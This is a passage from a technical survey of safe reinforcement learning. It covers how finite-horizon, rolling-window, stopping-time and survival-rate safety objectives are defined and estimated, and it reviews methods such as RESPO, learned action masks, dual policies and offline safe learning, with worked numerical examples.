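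*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves the equivalence for a fixed policy. Let $V(x)$ be the probability of staying safe forever from state $x$, and suppose it is positive somewhere. Then $V$ reaches its maximum at some safe state. At that state, $V$ equals its average over the possible next states, and this average can equal the maximum only if $V$ is also at its maximum at the next state with probability 1. The system therefore never leaves the set of states where $V$ is highest.

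The infinite-horizon probability is also very sensitive to errors in the model. If the true risk per step is one in a billion but the model puts it at zero, the computed probability of ever entering an unsafe state is 0 when the true probability is 1. Over $H$ steps, the same error changes the probability by at most $H$ billionths. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) points out that a bound on the one-step error does not usually carry over to an infinite horizon.

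### A finite horizon or a rolling window

The most common remedy is to fix a horizon $H$, as Schmid and colleagues do. This restores the ranking of policies, but the ranking can depend on $H$. Suppose the robot on the weak floor can cross a beam to a firmer floor that gives way with probability 0.0001 per step. Crossing takes one step and fails with probability 0.05.

| Measure | Stay on the weak floor | Cross at once |
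|---|---|---|
| Unsafe probability, 10 steps | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| Unsafe probability, 100 steps | 0.095 | 0.059 |
| Unsafe probability, 1,000 steps | 0.632 | 0.140 |
| Unsafe probability, no time limit | 1 | 1 |
| Long-run survival per step | 0.999 | 0.9999 |

Crossing is safer if the robot has at least 57 steps left. With a horizon of 50 steps, the robot stays on the weak floor. This is right if the job ends after 50 steps, but a mistake if the job lasts all day and the designer chose 50 to save computing time.

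Policies that depend on the time remaining are also harder to store and explain, so a designer may prefer a stationary policy, which treats every step alike. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) studies an agent that must reach a target while keeping its probability of hitting an obstacle below a bound. It shows that, even without a time limit, switching from a stationary policy to a time-dependent one can raise the probability of reaching the target from nearly 0 to nearly 1 at the same safety level.

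Suppose the agent can either wait safely or try an action that does nothing 90 per cent of the time and otherwise ends the run. When the run ends, the agent is at the obstacle with probability 0.01 and at the target with probability 0.99. A stationary policy that ever tries the action will keep trying until the run ends, so its risk is 0.01. If the bound is 0.0099, a stationary policy can therefore never try the action. A time-dependent policy can try it up to 43 times and then wait, which meets the bound and reaches the target with probability 0.98.

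A rolling window removes the need to choose an end date. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards* (2023) requires the agent to stay safe with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over an outlook window that starts from its current state, on the grounds that no agent can keep every state of a run safe when the environment is very uncertain. Shen and colleagues' constraint on the next $T$ steps has the same form.

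Because each window starts from a state that is still safe, the risk the agent has already survived no longer counts. The agent can meet such a constraint indefinitely while its total risk approaches 1. With a ten-step window and a permitted risk of 0.01, the constraint guarantees a survival probability of only $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, over 1,000 steps. The constraint can also rule out a good long-term choice. It lets the robot stay on the weak floor at every step, because the ten-step risk there is just under 0.01, but forbids the one crossing that would make the robot safer over a long shift.

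### Stopping when the task ends

Many tasks end when the agent finishes them, at a time nobody knows in advance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time*, Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2024) object to fixed-horizon safety constraints because an agent can satisfy one and still enter an unsafe state later. In their formulation, a run ends when the agent reaches the goal or first enters the forbidden set. They call a state $p$-safe under a policy if the probability of hitting the forbidden set before the goal is at most $p$.

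Because risk accumulates only until the stopping time, a faster policy can be safer overall even if it is riskier per step. Suppose that at each step a hurrying robot falls with probability 0.001 and reaches the exit with probability 0.02. Its chance of falling before it gets out is $0.001/0.021$, or 4.8 per cent. If it takes more care, it falls half as often per step but reaches the exit with probability only 0.005, so its chance of falling before it gets out rises to 9.1 per cent.

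The random end implied by a discount factor is different, because hurrying does not bring it any closer.

Mazumdar and colleagues assume that the stopping time is finite under every policy, but their formula contains a stronger condition, that every run ends within some fixed number of steps. Taken literally, this condition excludes the icy ramp, where the robot might stay put for any number of steps. It also excludes any grid world in which the agent can step back and forth, since it can do so any number of times. This leaves only problems in which no state can recur before the end, for instance because the state includes a clock. The horizon is then finite again, although a run may stop early.

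### Keeping the infinite horizon

Cordiano and colleagues return to the original question, the probability that a violation ever occurs, and look for systems in which it has a useful answer. Like Wagener and colleagues, they penalise only the first violation, but they use no discount or time limit.

They describe the condition for feasibility as a first-violation probability that decays to zero fast enough, but the risk at each step for an agent that is still safe is the quantity that has to shrink. On the weak floor, the probability that the first fall happens at step $t$ is $0.001 \times 0.999^{t-1}$, which decays exponentially but still adds up to 1 over all steps. If the risk at each step instead starts at 0.001 and shrinks by 1 per cent per step, the risks add up to 0.1 and the agent has about a 90 per cent chance of staying safe forever.

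Their main example is a system whose controller drives the state towards a target point at the origin, with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|x_t\|^2\big] \le c\,\theta^t\,\|x_0\|^2, \qquad 0 \le \theta < 1 .$$

If every unsafe state has $\|x\|^2 \ge a$, Markov's inequality bounds the probability of being unsafe at step $t$ by $c\,\theta^t\|x_0\|^2/a$. Adding up all the steps gives

$$\rho(\pi) \le \frac{c\,\|x_0\|^2}{a(1-\theta)} .$$

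If $c = 1$, $\theta = 0.9$ and the nearest unsafe state is 10 units from the origin, a system that starts 0.3 units from the origin has a probability of at most 0.009 of ever entering an unsafe state.

The example shows that arbitrarily large disturbances do not by themselves rule out a useful bound. It is consistent with the theorem about absorbing sets because the origin is an absorbing set. If the system starts exactly there, the right-hand side of the first inequality is zero, so the system never moves, which means the noise has to vanish at that point. A drone in wind that never stops has no such point, so it still cannot satisfy the infinite-horizon constraint.

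Cordiano and colleagues raise the multiplier $\lambda$ when the current policy is too risky and lower it when the policy is safer than necessary. $\lambda$ grows without limit if no policy meets the bound from a given starting state, which in principle identifies infeasible starts. In practice, they train a neural network for multipliers up to a chosen maximum, so an infeasible start may look like one that just needs a very large $\lambda$.

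They also claim that the procedure converges to a deterministic policy that is both optimal and feasible. The warehouse robot is a counterexample. With a bound of 0.01, $\lambda$ approaches 240, but the policy keeps switching between the short cut, which is too risky, and the long aisle, which earns less than choosing between the two by coin toss. The proof assumes that the risk of successive policies converges, which does not happen here.

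### Ranking policies by their survival rate

If every policy fails eventually, a designer can still ask which one lasts longest. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, build an objective from this idea. Let the matrix $P^0$ hold a policy's transition probabilities among the safe states only. Its rows can add up to less than 1, because the missing probability leads to $U$. If $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states, the probability of surviving $n$ steps is

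$$\mu\,(P^0)^n\,\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. For large $n$ this shrinks by a factor $\Lambda$ at each step, where $\Lambda$ is the leading eigenvalue of $P^0$. Lin and colleagues maximise $\log \Lambda$. On the two floors $\Lambda$ is 0.999 and 0.9999, so the objective distinguishes policies that the infinite-horizon probability treats as equal.

The eigenvalue describes only long-run survival, so it does not reflect risks that the agent takes once. The robot would cross to the firmer floor even if the beam broke 99 per cent of the time. Crossing gives the better chance of survival only after more than 5,000 steps, and a robot that stayed put would have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting that long. Lin and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any safe state to any other under every policy, which excludes a one-way crossing, but a temporary risk can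 still be large. The survival rate is therefore a much better objective for a machine that runs for a very long time than for one that has to survive its first day.

Their agent has two controllers. The emergency controller chooses its action to maximise the survival rate against the worst action that the regular controller could take. The regular controller minimises the average cost of the task. It calculates this average with altered transition probabilities,

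$$\hat p(j \mid i) = \frac{p(j \mid i)\, e(j)}{\Lambda\, e(i)},$$

where $e$ is the eigenvector that belongs to $\Lambda$ and is larger for states with better long-term prospects. For a fixed policy, these are the transition probabilities given that the agent survives indefinitely. (The learning algorithm simplifies this by using a separate eigenvector for each pair of actions.)

The worst-case design guarantees a minimum survival rate, but its regular controller isn't optimised to exceed that minimum. The altered probabilities describe only runs that survive, so they remove any difference in risk between two regular actions. The regular controller will then take the lower-cost action even if it is more dangerous. Under the bi-level objective, by contrast, cost matters only among the safest policies.

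Lin and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid with three hazardous cells between the start and the goal, and on a simplified version of a simulated car task with 169 safe states. The emergency controller could switch on a shield that blocked any move into danger but could slow progress. Training took 150,000 steps on the grid and 300,000 on the car task, with 100 random seeds each. In test runs of up to 60 decisions, the learned policies never entered an unsafe state and often reached the goal. Two earlier methods, RCRL and RESPO, reached the goal less often and had a high probability of entering an unsafe state.

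The shield made zero risk possible in both tests, so $\Lambda$ could reach 1. An ordinary action mask would have found the same safe actions. The experiments therefore do not show how well the method ranks policies when all of them eventually fail, which is when a survival rate is needed. The car task also violated the assumption that the agent can get from any safe state to any other.

### Changing the aim from state to state

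Another group of methods maximises reward only in states from which the agent can stay safe. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) introduced one such method, RESPO, in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In a deterministic problem, if some policy can avoid all violations from a given state, RESPO maximises reward there subject to having no violations. Otherwise, it minimises the discounted total of future violations.

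RCRL, which Ganai and colleagues extended, minimises the worst single future violation. This gives an agent that cannot avoid one serious violation no incentive to avoid smaller ones or to return to safety afterwards. Ganai and colleagues proved that their objective brings the agent back to safety with the smallest discounted total of violations, if a return is possible and the discount factor is close enough to 1. The proof covers only deterministic problems.

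With random transitions, RESPO mixes the two aims. It maximises

$$V^\pi(s)\,\big(1 - \phi^*(s)\big) - V_c^\pi(s)\,\phi^*(s),$$

where $V^\pi$ is the expected return, $V_c^\pi$ is the expected discounted violation cost and $\phi^*$ is the unsafe probability of the safest policy. "Safest" here means the lowest expected violation cost, so $\phi^*$ need not be the lowest achievable unsafe probability. Of the two risky policies on the staff walkway, RESPO would count Policy C as safer, although it enters more often.

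Persistent noise affects this objective and MaxSafe in opposite ways. Without a time limit, $\phi^*$ equals 1 everywhere, so the reward term disappears and only safety is left. The algorithm avoids this by learning a discounted estimate of $\phi^*$, but the discount factor then determines the weight on reward. For a robot that stays on the weak floor, the discounted estimate is 0.09 with $\gamma = 0.99$, 0.50 with $\gamma = 0.999$ and 0.91 with $\gamma = 0.9999$. A designer who changes $\gamma$ for technical reasons may not realise that this also shifts the balance between reward and safety. The algorithm also enforces the requirement of no violations with a multiplier, which keeps rising as long as violations continue.

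In the RESPO paper's experiments on simulated robots and drones, with observations of up to 76 dimensions, RESPO usually earned the highest reward of the safety-constrained methods, and it had no violations on HalfCheetah. On a task where the agent had to press the right buttons among moving obstacles, RCRL earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. A standard Lagrangian method with its cost limit set to zero had few violations but earned almost nothing. Lin and colleagues' poor results for RESPO come from much smaller problems and a different measure of success, so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

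In *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) look for a deterministic policy because it is easier to explain. In every state, the agent should take the best-performing action whose risk is at most a threshold $\theta$ or, if there is none, the least unsafe action. However, a learner that follows this rule may never settle on a policy.

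Their counterexample has two ordinary states in a row, with failure at the left end and the goal at the right. In the left-hand state the agent chooses a direction and moves that way with probability 0.7, and otherwise moves the other way. In the right-hand state it has no choice: it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise goes back. Each step costs 1, so going left has the better return, because it tends to end the run sooner by failing. With $\theta = 0.85$, the learner sees these risks:

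| Current policy | Risk of going left once, then following the policy | Risk of going right once, then following the policy | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.82 | 0.59 | Always left |
| Always left | 0.89 | 0.73 | Always right |

While the agent always goes right, a single move to the left looks acceptable, so the learner switches to always going left. That policy is too risky, so the learner switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. The action mask for the bi-level objective avoids this cycle because it is based on the safest behaviour that could follow each action, which does not depend on the policy being learned.

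Lee and colleagues stop the cycle with recursive constraints, which keep an action forbidden once it has exceeded the threshold. In the example, the learner always goes right from the third round on. A wrong early estimate could permanently forbid a good action, so they apply the constraints to longer and longer horizons instead of to successive rounds of learning. They start with the risk of the next step, which does not depend on the policy.

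In a follow-up, *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* (2023), the same three researchers derived an update rule and proved it stable, but it gave more cautious policies than recursive constraints. They then relaxed the rule with adaptive hysteresis, which makes a switch harder to reverse. The relaxed version settled on the counterexample and was less cautious than both earlier methods, but they describe it as a heuristic. Lin and colleagues use a similar safeguard, changing the emergency action only if the alternative is better by a fixed margin.

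Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, study how much harm an agent does while it learns, without assuming that safe actions always exist. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, runs of $H$ steps and $T$ steps in total, their algorithm SUCBVI keeps total violation to at most $\sqrt{ST}$ and total loss of reward to at most $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 states, the bound on the average violation per step falls from about 0.01 after a million steps to 0.001 after a hundred million. A second bound on violation, $S/C_{\text{gap}} + S^2AH^2$, hardly grows with $T$, but it is large when the problem's gap $C_{\text{gap}}$ is small. A related algorithm explores without any reward signal and keeps the $\sqrt{ST}$ bound on violations.

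These guarantees help an agent that may enter states with no safe action, but they cannot hold under persistent noise. If every policy had at least a 0.001 chance of a violation of fixed size at each step, the expected total violation would grow at least in proportion to $T$ and eventually exceed any multiple of $\sqrt{T}$.

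## Learning low-risk policies from data

An agent without a model learns about unsafe states mainly by entering them, which a low-risk policy rarely does. This makes a small probability of entering an unsafe state hard to learn and even harder to check.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a designer tests a finished policy in $n$ independent runs and sees no failure. If the unsafe probability is really $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

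$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 runs in which a policy never enters an unsafe state, the upper bound on its risk is about 0.001. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million such runs, and no number of runs lowers it to zero. A policy with a risk of one in a billion would pass the 3,000-run test 99.9997 per cent of the time.

Comparing two small risks takes far more runs than bounding one. For a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, each policy needs about

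$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

runs. This gives the 1.5 million trips per aisle that the warehouse designer needs to tell 0.0010 from 0.0009. Telling 0.0010 from 0.0005 takes only about 47,000. The first level of the bi-level objective is therefore most expensive to learn when the policies differ least in the harm they do.

Choosing policies by their clean records makes those records even weaker evidence of safety. If a hundred candidate policies all have a risk of 0.001, about five of them will get through 3,000 runs without a failure, and those five are no safer than the rest. Bounding all hundred risks by 0.001 at once, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 7,600 clean runs per policy. The bound holds only for the conditions of the test, so runs on dry roads do not bound the risk on ice.

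### Training a critic on rare failures

A safety critic has to solve the same estimation problem for every state and action, using a neural network that generalises from its training examples. Srinivasan and colleagues gave their critic only a label that marks each state as a failure or not. They argue that a fallen robot is easy to recognise, but the conditions that lead to a fall are hard to write down in advance.

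The critic learns the risk of earlier actions from its estimates for later ones. When the agent falls, the last action before the fall gets a target of 1, which raises the critic's estimate for that action. The next time the algorithm updates the action before it, the target includes this higher estimate, and so on back along the run. Srinivasan and colleagues discount the estimate at each step, which distorts it for late failures.

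The agent has to see many failures, so its exploring policy is deliberately random. But a critic trained on these random runs overestimates the risk of actions that are safe if the agent acts carefully afterwards. Suppose a corridor has ten junctions, and at each one a random robot turns into a pit a quarter of the time. The robot then falls with probability $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or about 0.94. The critic would therefore rate entering the corridor as very risky, and an agent relying on it would avoid the corridor even though a careful robot could walk through with no risk.

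Srinivasan and colleagues therefore alternate between two kinds of run. In the first, the exploring policy learns the task without a mask and is allowed to fall. In the second, collected at intervals, the critic's current mask removes every action with an estimated risk above a threshold. The critic trains only on complete runs of the second kind, so as the mask improves, its estimates come to reflect the risk of an action for an agent that will keep acting carefully afterwards. Both kinds of run take place on the easy training task, for instance in a simulator or with a slow robot and a person standing by. The finished critic reduced failures in the navigation and walking tasks, and also in a task where a five-fingered robot hand had to handle an object without dropping it.

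The critic still estimates risk under the policy that the current mask produces, which may be more dangerous than the safest policy. *RECREG* adds a separate backup policy trained only for safety. A shield replaces the main policy's action whenever the estimated risk of taking it and then switching to the backup is too high. As the backup policy improves, the shield can allow more actions. Early in training, however, the risk estimates may be wrong, so the shield may let dangerous actions through.

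Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* that constraints on exploration often make agents too conservative. An agent that wrongly masks an action stops trying it, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

### Learning the action mask

Fan and colleagues built a Q-learning algorithm for the bi-level objective itself. It updates its estimates of action values after every step and learns the action mask at the same time. They proved that the mask learning converges.

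A simple learner of this kind keeps two tables. The first, $G(s,a)$, estimates the lowest unsafe probability achievable after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Fan and colleagues use estimates of this sort, which they call state-action reachability estimation functions. When the agent arrives in $s'$, the learner moves $G$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target:

$$G(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,G(s,a) + \alpha\,y, \qquad y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s' \in U,\\ \min_{a'} G(s',a') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

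The estimated mask $\hat M(s)$ keeps the actions whose $G$ is lowest, or within a small tolerance of the lowest. The second table estimates the return, and looks ahead only to permitted actions:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \hat M(s')} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

For the warehouse robot, all the risk estimates start at 0, so the mask permits all three routes. The robot soon learns that the short cut gives the highest reward and keeps taking it until it falls, after 50 trips on average. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the fall raises the short cut's estimate to 0.1, and the mask then blocks the short cut. The aisles never cause a fall, so their estimates stay at 0 and the mask still permits both.

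This no longer works if every action carries some risk. Suppose the agent has ten actions in a state, each with a true risk of 0.01, and has tried each of them 100 times. There is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of them has not failed yet. A learner that uses simple averages then estimates the lowest risk as 0, passes this estimate back to earlier states, and masks actions that are just as safe as the ones it keeps. Taking the minimum of noisy estimates understates future risk, and the error is largest for actions the agent has rarely tried.

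#### Polarisation

A hard mask on actions suits problems where the estimates fit in a small table. With a neural network, a tiny change in one estimate can add or remove an action, and the return estimates then change abruptly. Fan and colleagues generalise the mask by "polarising" the Q-function, giving low values to unsafe state-action pairs so that the agent is unlikely to choose them.

Subtracting an amount proportional to the extra risk, $K\,(G(s,a) - \min_{a'} G(s,a'))$, has the same weakness as a fixed penalty for failure, since $K$ must be larger the safer the short cut becomes. To act like a mask, the reduction has to become large as soon as the extra risk exceeds a small tolerance. The designer has to choose how steep to make it, because a steeper reduction rules out more actions with small extra risks but is more sensitive to errors in $G$.

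#### Replaying the important samples

Many algorithms store past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from random samples. If one transition in 10,000 is a failure, a random batch of 256 has only a 2.5 per cent chance of containing one. To cope with such sparse safety signals, Fan and colleagues instead favour the transitions with the largest errors in the reachability estimates, measured by the gap between the current estimate and its target.

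Favouring failures also distorts the probabilities that the critic is trying to learn, unless the algorithm corrects for it. Take the short cut, with its true risk of 0.02, and suppose the learner replays each transition in proportion to its error. If the current estimate is $q$, a fall has an error of $1-q$ and a safe trip has an error of $q$. The upward and downward corrections balance when

$$0.02\,(1-q)^2 = 0.98\,q^2,$$

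which gives $q = 0.125$, more than six times the true risk.

This can even reverse the ranking of two actions. Under the same rule, two successive steps with a risk of 0.01 each (about 0.02 in total) would get an estimate of 0.17, while a single step with a risk of 0.03 would get 0.15, so the learner would choose the single step, which is more dangerous. The standard correction weights each replayed transition in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. This restores the right average but leaves the failures with large errors and small weights.

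Fan and colleagues tested their methods on autonomous driving and safe control tasks, and report near-maximal safety and the best trade-off between reward and safety. They introduced polarisation and the new form of replay to make large experiments possible, so the good results depend on these additions as well as on the algorithm with learned masks. Test runs alone also cannot show that a policy has the lowest possible risk, because the designer would have to know what the lowest risk is.

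### The safety paradox

As a learned policy gets safer, fewer failures enter the buffer, so the risk estimates get worse and the policy may become dangerous again. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. They contrast it with ordinary rewards, where success gives the agent more of the signal it learns from.

Their analysis uses the discounted score $F^\pi(x) = \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N}]$, where $N$ now stands for the step at which the first violation happens. Let $\hat F$ be the average of $\gamma^N$ over $K$ runs from the same state, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of $N$. They proved that

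$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|\hat F - F|}{F}\right] \le \frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt K} + \frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\,\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}} .$$

A safer policy takes longer to fail, so $\mu$ is larger and $\gamma^\mu$ is smaller, which increases the second term. Another theorem gives conditions under which $\sigma$ also grows.

A random walk illustrates this. An agent starts ten steps from an unsafe state, and each move takes it one step closer with probability $p$ or one step further away with probability $1-p$. The mean time to failure is $10/(2p-1)$ and its variance is $40p(1-p)/(2p-1)^3$. At $p = 0.9$ the agent fails after 12.5 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. At $p = 0.6$ it lasts 50 steps, with a standard deviation of 35. (The paper's variance formula multiplies by the square of the distance instead of the distance, but the conclusion survives the correction.)

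This bound is very loose, and its growth doesn't prove that the error grows. Its second term does not contain $K$, so that term doesn't shrink as runs are added, even though the average of enough runs becomes arbitrarily accurate. For two floors that give way with probability 0.1 and 0.001 per step, with $\gamma = 0.97$ and 100 runs on each, the bound is 0.14 for the first and about $10^{16}$ for the second. The actual expected relative errors are at most 0.023 and 0.39.

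So the paradox does occur on these floors, though it is much milder than the bound suggests. But it concerns relative error, while the typical absolute error falls from about 0.018 on the weaker floor to 0.012 on the firmer one. A mask that compares the score with a fixed threshold depends on the absolute error, so it need not get worse as the policy improves. Ranking two very safe policies, which the bi-level objective requires, depends on the relative error.

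The theorems also do not cover the policies a designer most wants, those that will probably never fail. They apply only to states from which the average time to failure is finite, and the result about $\sigma$ also requires each step to bring the agent closer to failure with probability at least one half. Neither theorem applies to the random walk with $p = 0.4$, which drifts away from failure and has only a 1.7 per cent chance of ever reaching it.

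#### A second policy that looks for trouble

Yang and colleagues remedy this by training two policies. The primary policy is trained to perform the task, and the dual policy is trained to violate the constraint as soon as possible while staying close to the primary one. Whenever the running share of the primary policy's actions that look safe exceeds 95 per cent, the dual policy collects half of the samples, with the total number unchanged.

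It is important that the dual policy stays close to the primary policy, because the primary policy would learn little from failures on the far side of the map. In the plotted trajectories, the two policies take nearly the same route, but the primary policy steers around each hazard while the dual policy goes through it.

The mixed data no longer represent the primary policy, so the algorithm reweights them. For each sample that the dual policy reached after $t$ steps, it divides the primary policy's probability of each action by the dual policy's, then multiplies these ratios over the $t$ steps to get the weight. If each ratio is 0.9, the weight after 100 steps is 0.00003. A limit on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much they differ, is meant to keep the weights from becoming this small. But the limit in the experiments was 5, which allows a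 typical ratio as low as 0.007 at each step, so the limit alone can't explain why training was stable.

The experiments covered 14 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with two million steps of training and five runs each. The clearest comparison is with the same algorithm without the dual policy:

| Task | Unsafe steps per run, without | Unsafe steps per run, with | Return, without | Return, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
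| PointGoal | 0.61 | 0.09 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| PointPush | 0.78 | 0.44 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| Hopper | 2.23 | 0.33 | 2,948 | 3,119 |
| Humanoid | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5,351 | 5,270 |
| Walker2d | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2,787 | 2,620 |

On PointPush, the results varied so much between training runs that the difference may be due to chance. On average across all 14 tasks, the version with the dual policy had the fewest unsafe steps of the nine algorithms and a return close to the highest.

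Without the dual policy, violations made up less than 1 per cent of the buffer on nearly every task, and the number of unsafe steps kept jumping up even late in training. With the dual policy, the share of violations was about ten times higher on most tasks. The critics' errors also clustered much more tightly around zero on the four tasks where Yang and colleagues compared the critics with complete runs. But more violations are not always better, because starting the dual policy at a safe share of 50 per cent instead of 95 raised the average number of unsafe steps over eight tasks roughly sevenfold, mostly because of one task.

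These figures are averages of $N$ in its earlier sense, the number of unsafe steps, so they give only an upper bound on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. On PointGoal that probability is at most 0.09, which still allows a failure in about one run in eleven. Yang and colleagues intend the method for training in a simulator, where failures are harmless. Because it uses a policy that seeks out crashes, it is unsuitable for a designer who can train only on a real robot.

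### Counting how bad a violation is

Another way to get more out of rare failures is to record their size. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, replace the yes-or-no violation label with a number $s(x)$ between 0 and 1, which is 0 in safe states and grows with the size of the violation. Their risk score satisfies

$$F(x) = s(x) + \gamma\,\big(1 - s(x)\big)\,\mathbb{E}[F(x')].$$

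If every violation has $s = 1$, this is the score $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^N]$ again. When $s$ is smaller, a minor violation such as a slight scrape removes only part of the weight, and the run continues.

Grading gives a smoother signal but changes the objective. A policy that scrapes a wall once in every run with $s = 0.01$ scores about 0.01, while a policy that crashes in 2 per cent of runs with $s = 1$ scores about 0.02. The first policy looks safer, although it enters an unsafe state with probability 1.

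To update the policy, Hao and colleagues compute one direction that raises the return and another that lowers the risk score. If the two conflict, the algorithm removes the opposing parts, much as Pan and colleagues do, and adds what is left with equal weight. They proved that a small enough step along the result improves both the return and the risk score if both directions are exact. In practice, the algorithm estimates them from samples.

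They report the episode violation rate on four tasks, which is closer to the unsafe probability than a count of unsafe steps. Each cell of the table gives this rate in per cent, followed by the return:

| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | DoggoGoal | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | 4.91 / 23.7 | 0.48 / 28.6 | 0.30 / 25.1 | 4.49 / 13.9 |
| FRI | 4.78 / 18.1 | 6.56 / 30.7 | 8.29 / 10.1 | 83.55 / 25.9 |
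| CPO | 50.17 / 22.4 | 46.89 / 12.7 | 4.79 / 25.7 | 26.12 / 17.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 46.50 / 19.3 | 48.47 / 25.8 | 3.29 / 21.9 | 17.63 / 3.3 |

FRI learns a yes-or-no version of the same score. Its violation rates are much lower than those of older methods, but the lowest, 0.30 per cent, is still three times the 0.1 per cent that 3,000 runs without a violation could support. On two of the four tasks, the rate is between 4 and 5 per cent. The comparison doesn't include MaxSafe, so it doesn't show whether giving safety strict priority would have done better.

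### Learning from a fixed dataset

Sometimes the agent is not allowed to experiment, and the designer has only records of past runs. For this setting, *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that first adjusts the policy for safety, by lowering its expected cost, then adjusts the same network to raise its reward. In both phases the policy must stay close to the one that collected the data, because the records contain no evidence about actions that nobody took.

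The order of training resembles MaxSafe's, but the first phase minimises an expected cost instead of the unsafe probability, and the second phase requires the cost to stay below a limit $\kappa$ rather than at its minimum. A policy within the limit may therefore take on more cost in exchange for reward, as long as it stays below $\kappa$.

The experiments reflect this. On 12 simulated tasks, with costs scaled so that the limit is 1, LexiSafe and two earlier methods, FISOR and LSPC-O, met the limit every time:

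| Method | Reward, Safety Gymnasium | Cost | Reward, Bullet Safety Gym | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

Of the three methods, LexiSafe earned the highest reward but also had the highest costs. Yang, Liu and colleagues consider any cost below the limit equally safe, and by that standard their method is the best. A designer who put low cost ahead of reward would choose FISOR. LexiSafe was tested on 250 runs per task, so even if every run had been safe, the probability of an unsafe run could still have been 1.2 per cent.

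A second version of the algorithm handles several ranked costs. In a driving simulator, it first reduced crashes, then speeding, and then raised the reward while keeping both costs within their limits. When the designers reversed the order of the two costs, it reduced speeding first. They also trained a standard algorithm on the reward minus a weighted sum of the costs, but none of the weights they tried for crashes, from 10 to 5,000, gave a satisfactory policy. This result supports ranking the objectives in practice, although one simulator and four weights are weak evidence against weighting in general.

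The theory bounds how far the first phase's cost can exceed $\kappa$. This bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples and grows with a coverage constant $\mathcal{C}$, the largest ratio between how often the learned policy visits a state-action pair and how often the data do. With an effective horizon of $T = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the number of samples needed for accuracy $\epsilon$ is proportional to $T^4/\epsilon^2$. The experiments use a discount factor of 0.995, which gives $T = 200$, and at $\epsilon = 0.1$ this factor alone is $1.6 \times 10^{11}$. The bound is therefore more useful for seeing what makes the problem hard than for choosing a dataset size. The proof also drops a term, which is justified only if the learned policy's actions look at least as safe, on average, as those of the best safe policy.

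Even data with good coverage can miss rare failures. Once the short cut has its railing, the records of 1,000 trips along it will probably contain no fall. No algorithm can tell from such records that the short cut is more dangerous than the long aisle, however strictly it ranks safety above reward.

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) avoids the need for examples of failure by collecting data with a policy that never leaves a known safe set. The learner then considers only actions that this policy might take. On CartPole, a small task in which a cart balances a pole, the method learned optimal behaviour from a collecting policy that was safe but not optimal. Most of the other methods failed to learn from the same data or were unstable. Because the method relies on the collecting policy for safety, someone must establish beforehand that this policy is safe. If it is imperfect, the designer must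 trade some safety against performance.

### What extra knowledge can add

Counting failures uses only whether each run failed. A designer who knows something about how failures happen can learn much more from the same amount of data.

One way to use such knowledge is a barrier certificate, a function $B(s) \ge 0$ that is at least 1 in every unsafe state and does not rise on average while the agent is still safe:

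$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[B(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t] \le B(s_t).$$

If each run is stopped at its first unsafe state, the average of $B$ over runs at any later time is at most $B(s_0)$. Since $B$ is at least 1 for every run that has failed, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is also at most $B(s_0)$.

For the random walk, let $L$ be the distance to the unsafe state at the start and $d$ the current distance. When $p < 0.5$, the function $B = (p/(1-p))^{d}$ meets the condition exactly. Suppose the designer doesn't know $p$, but knows that it is the same everywhere and that the moves are independent. If the true value is 0.4, about 9,000 observed moves are enough to show with reasonable confidence that $p$ is at most 0.41. With $L = 30$, the certificate then bounds the unsafe probability at

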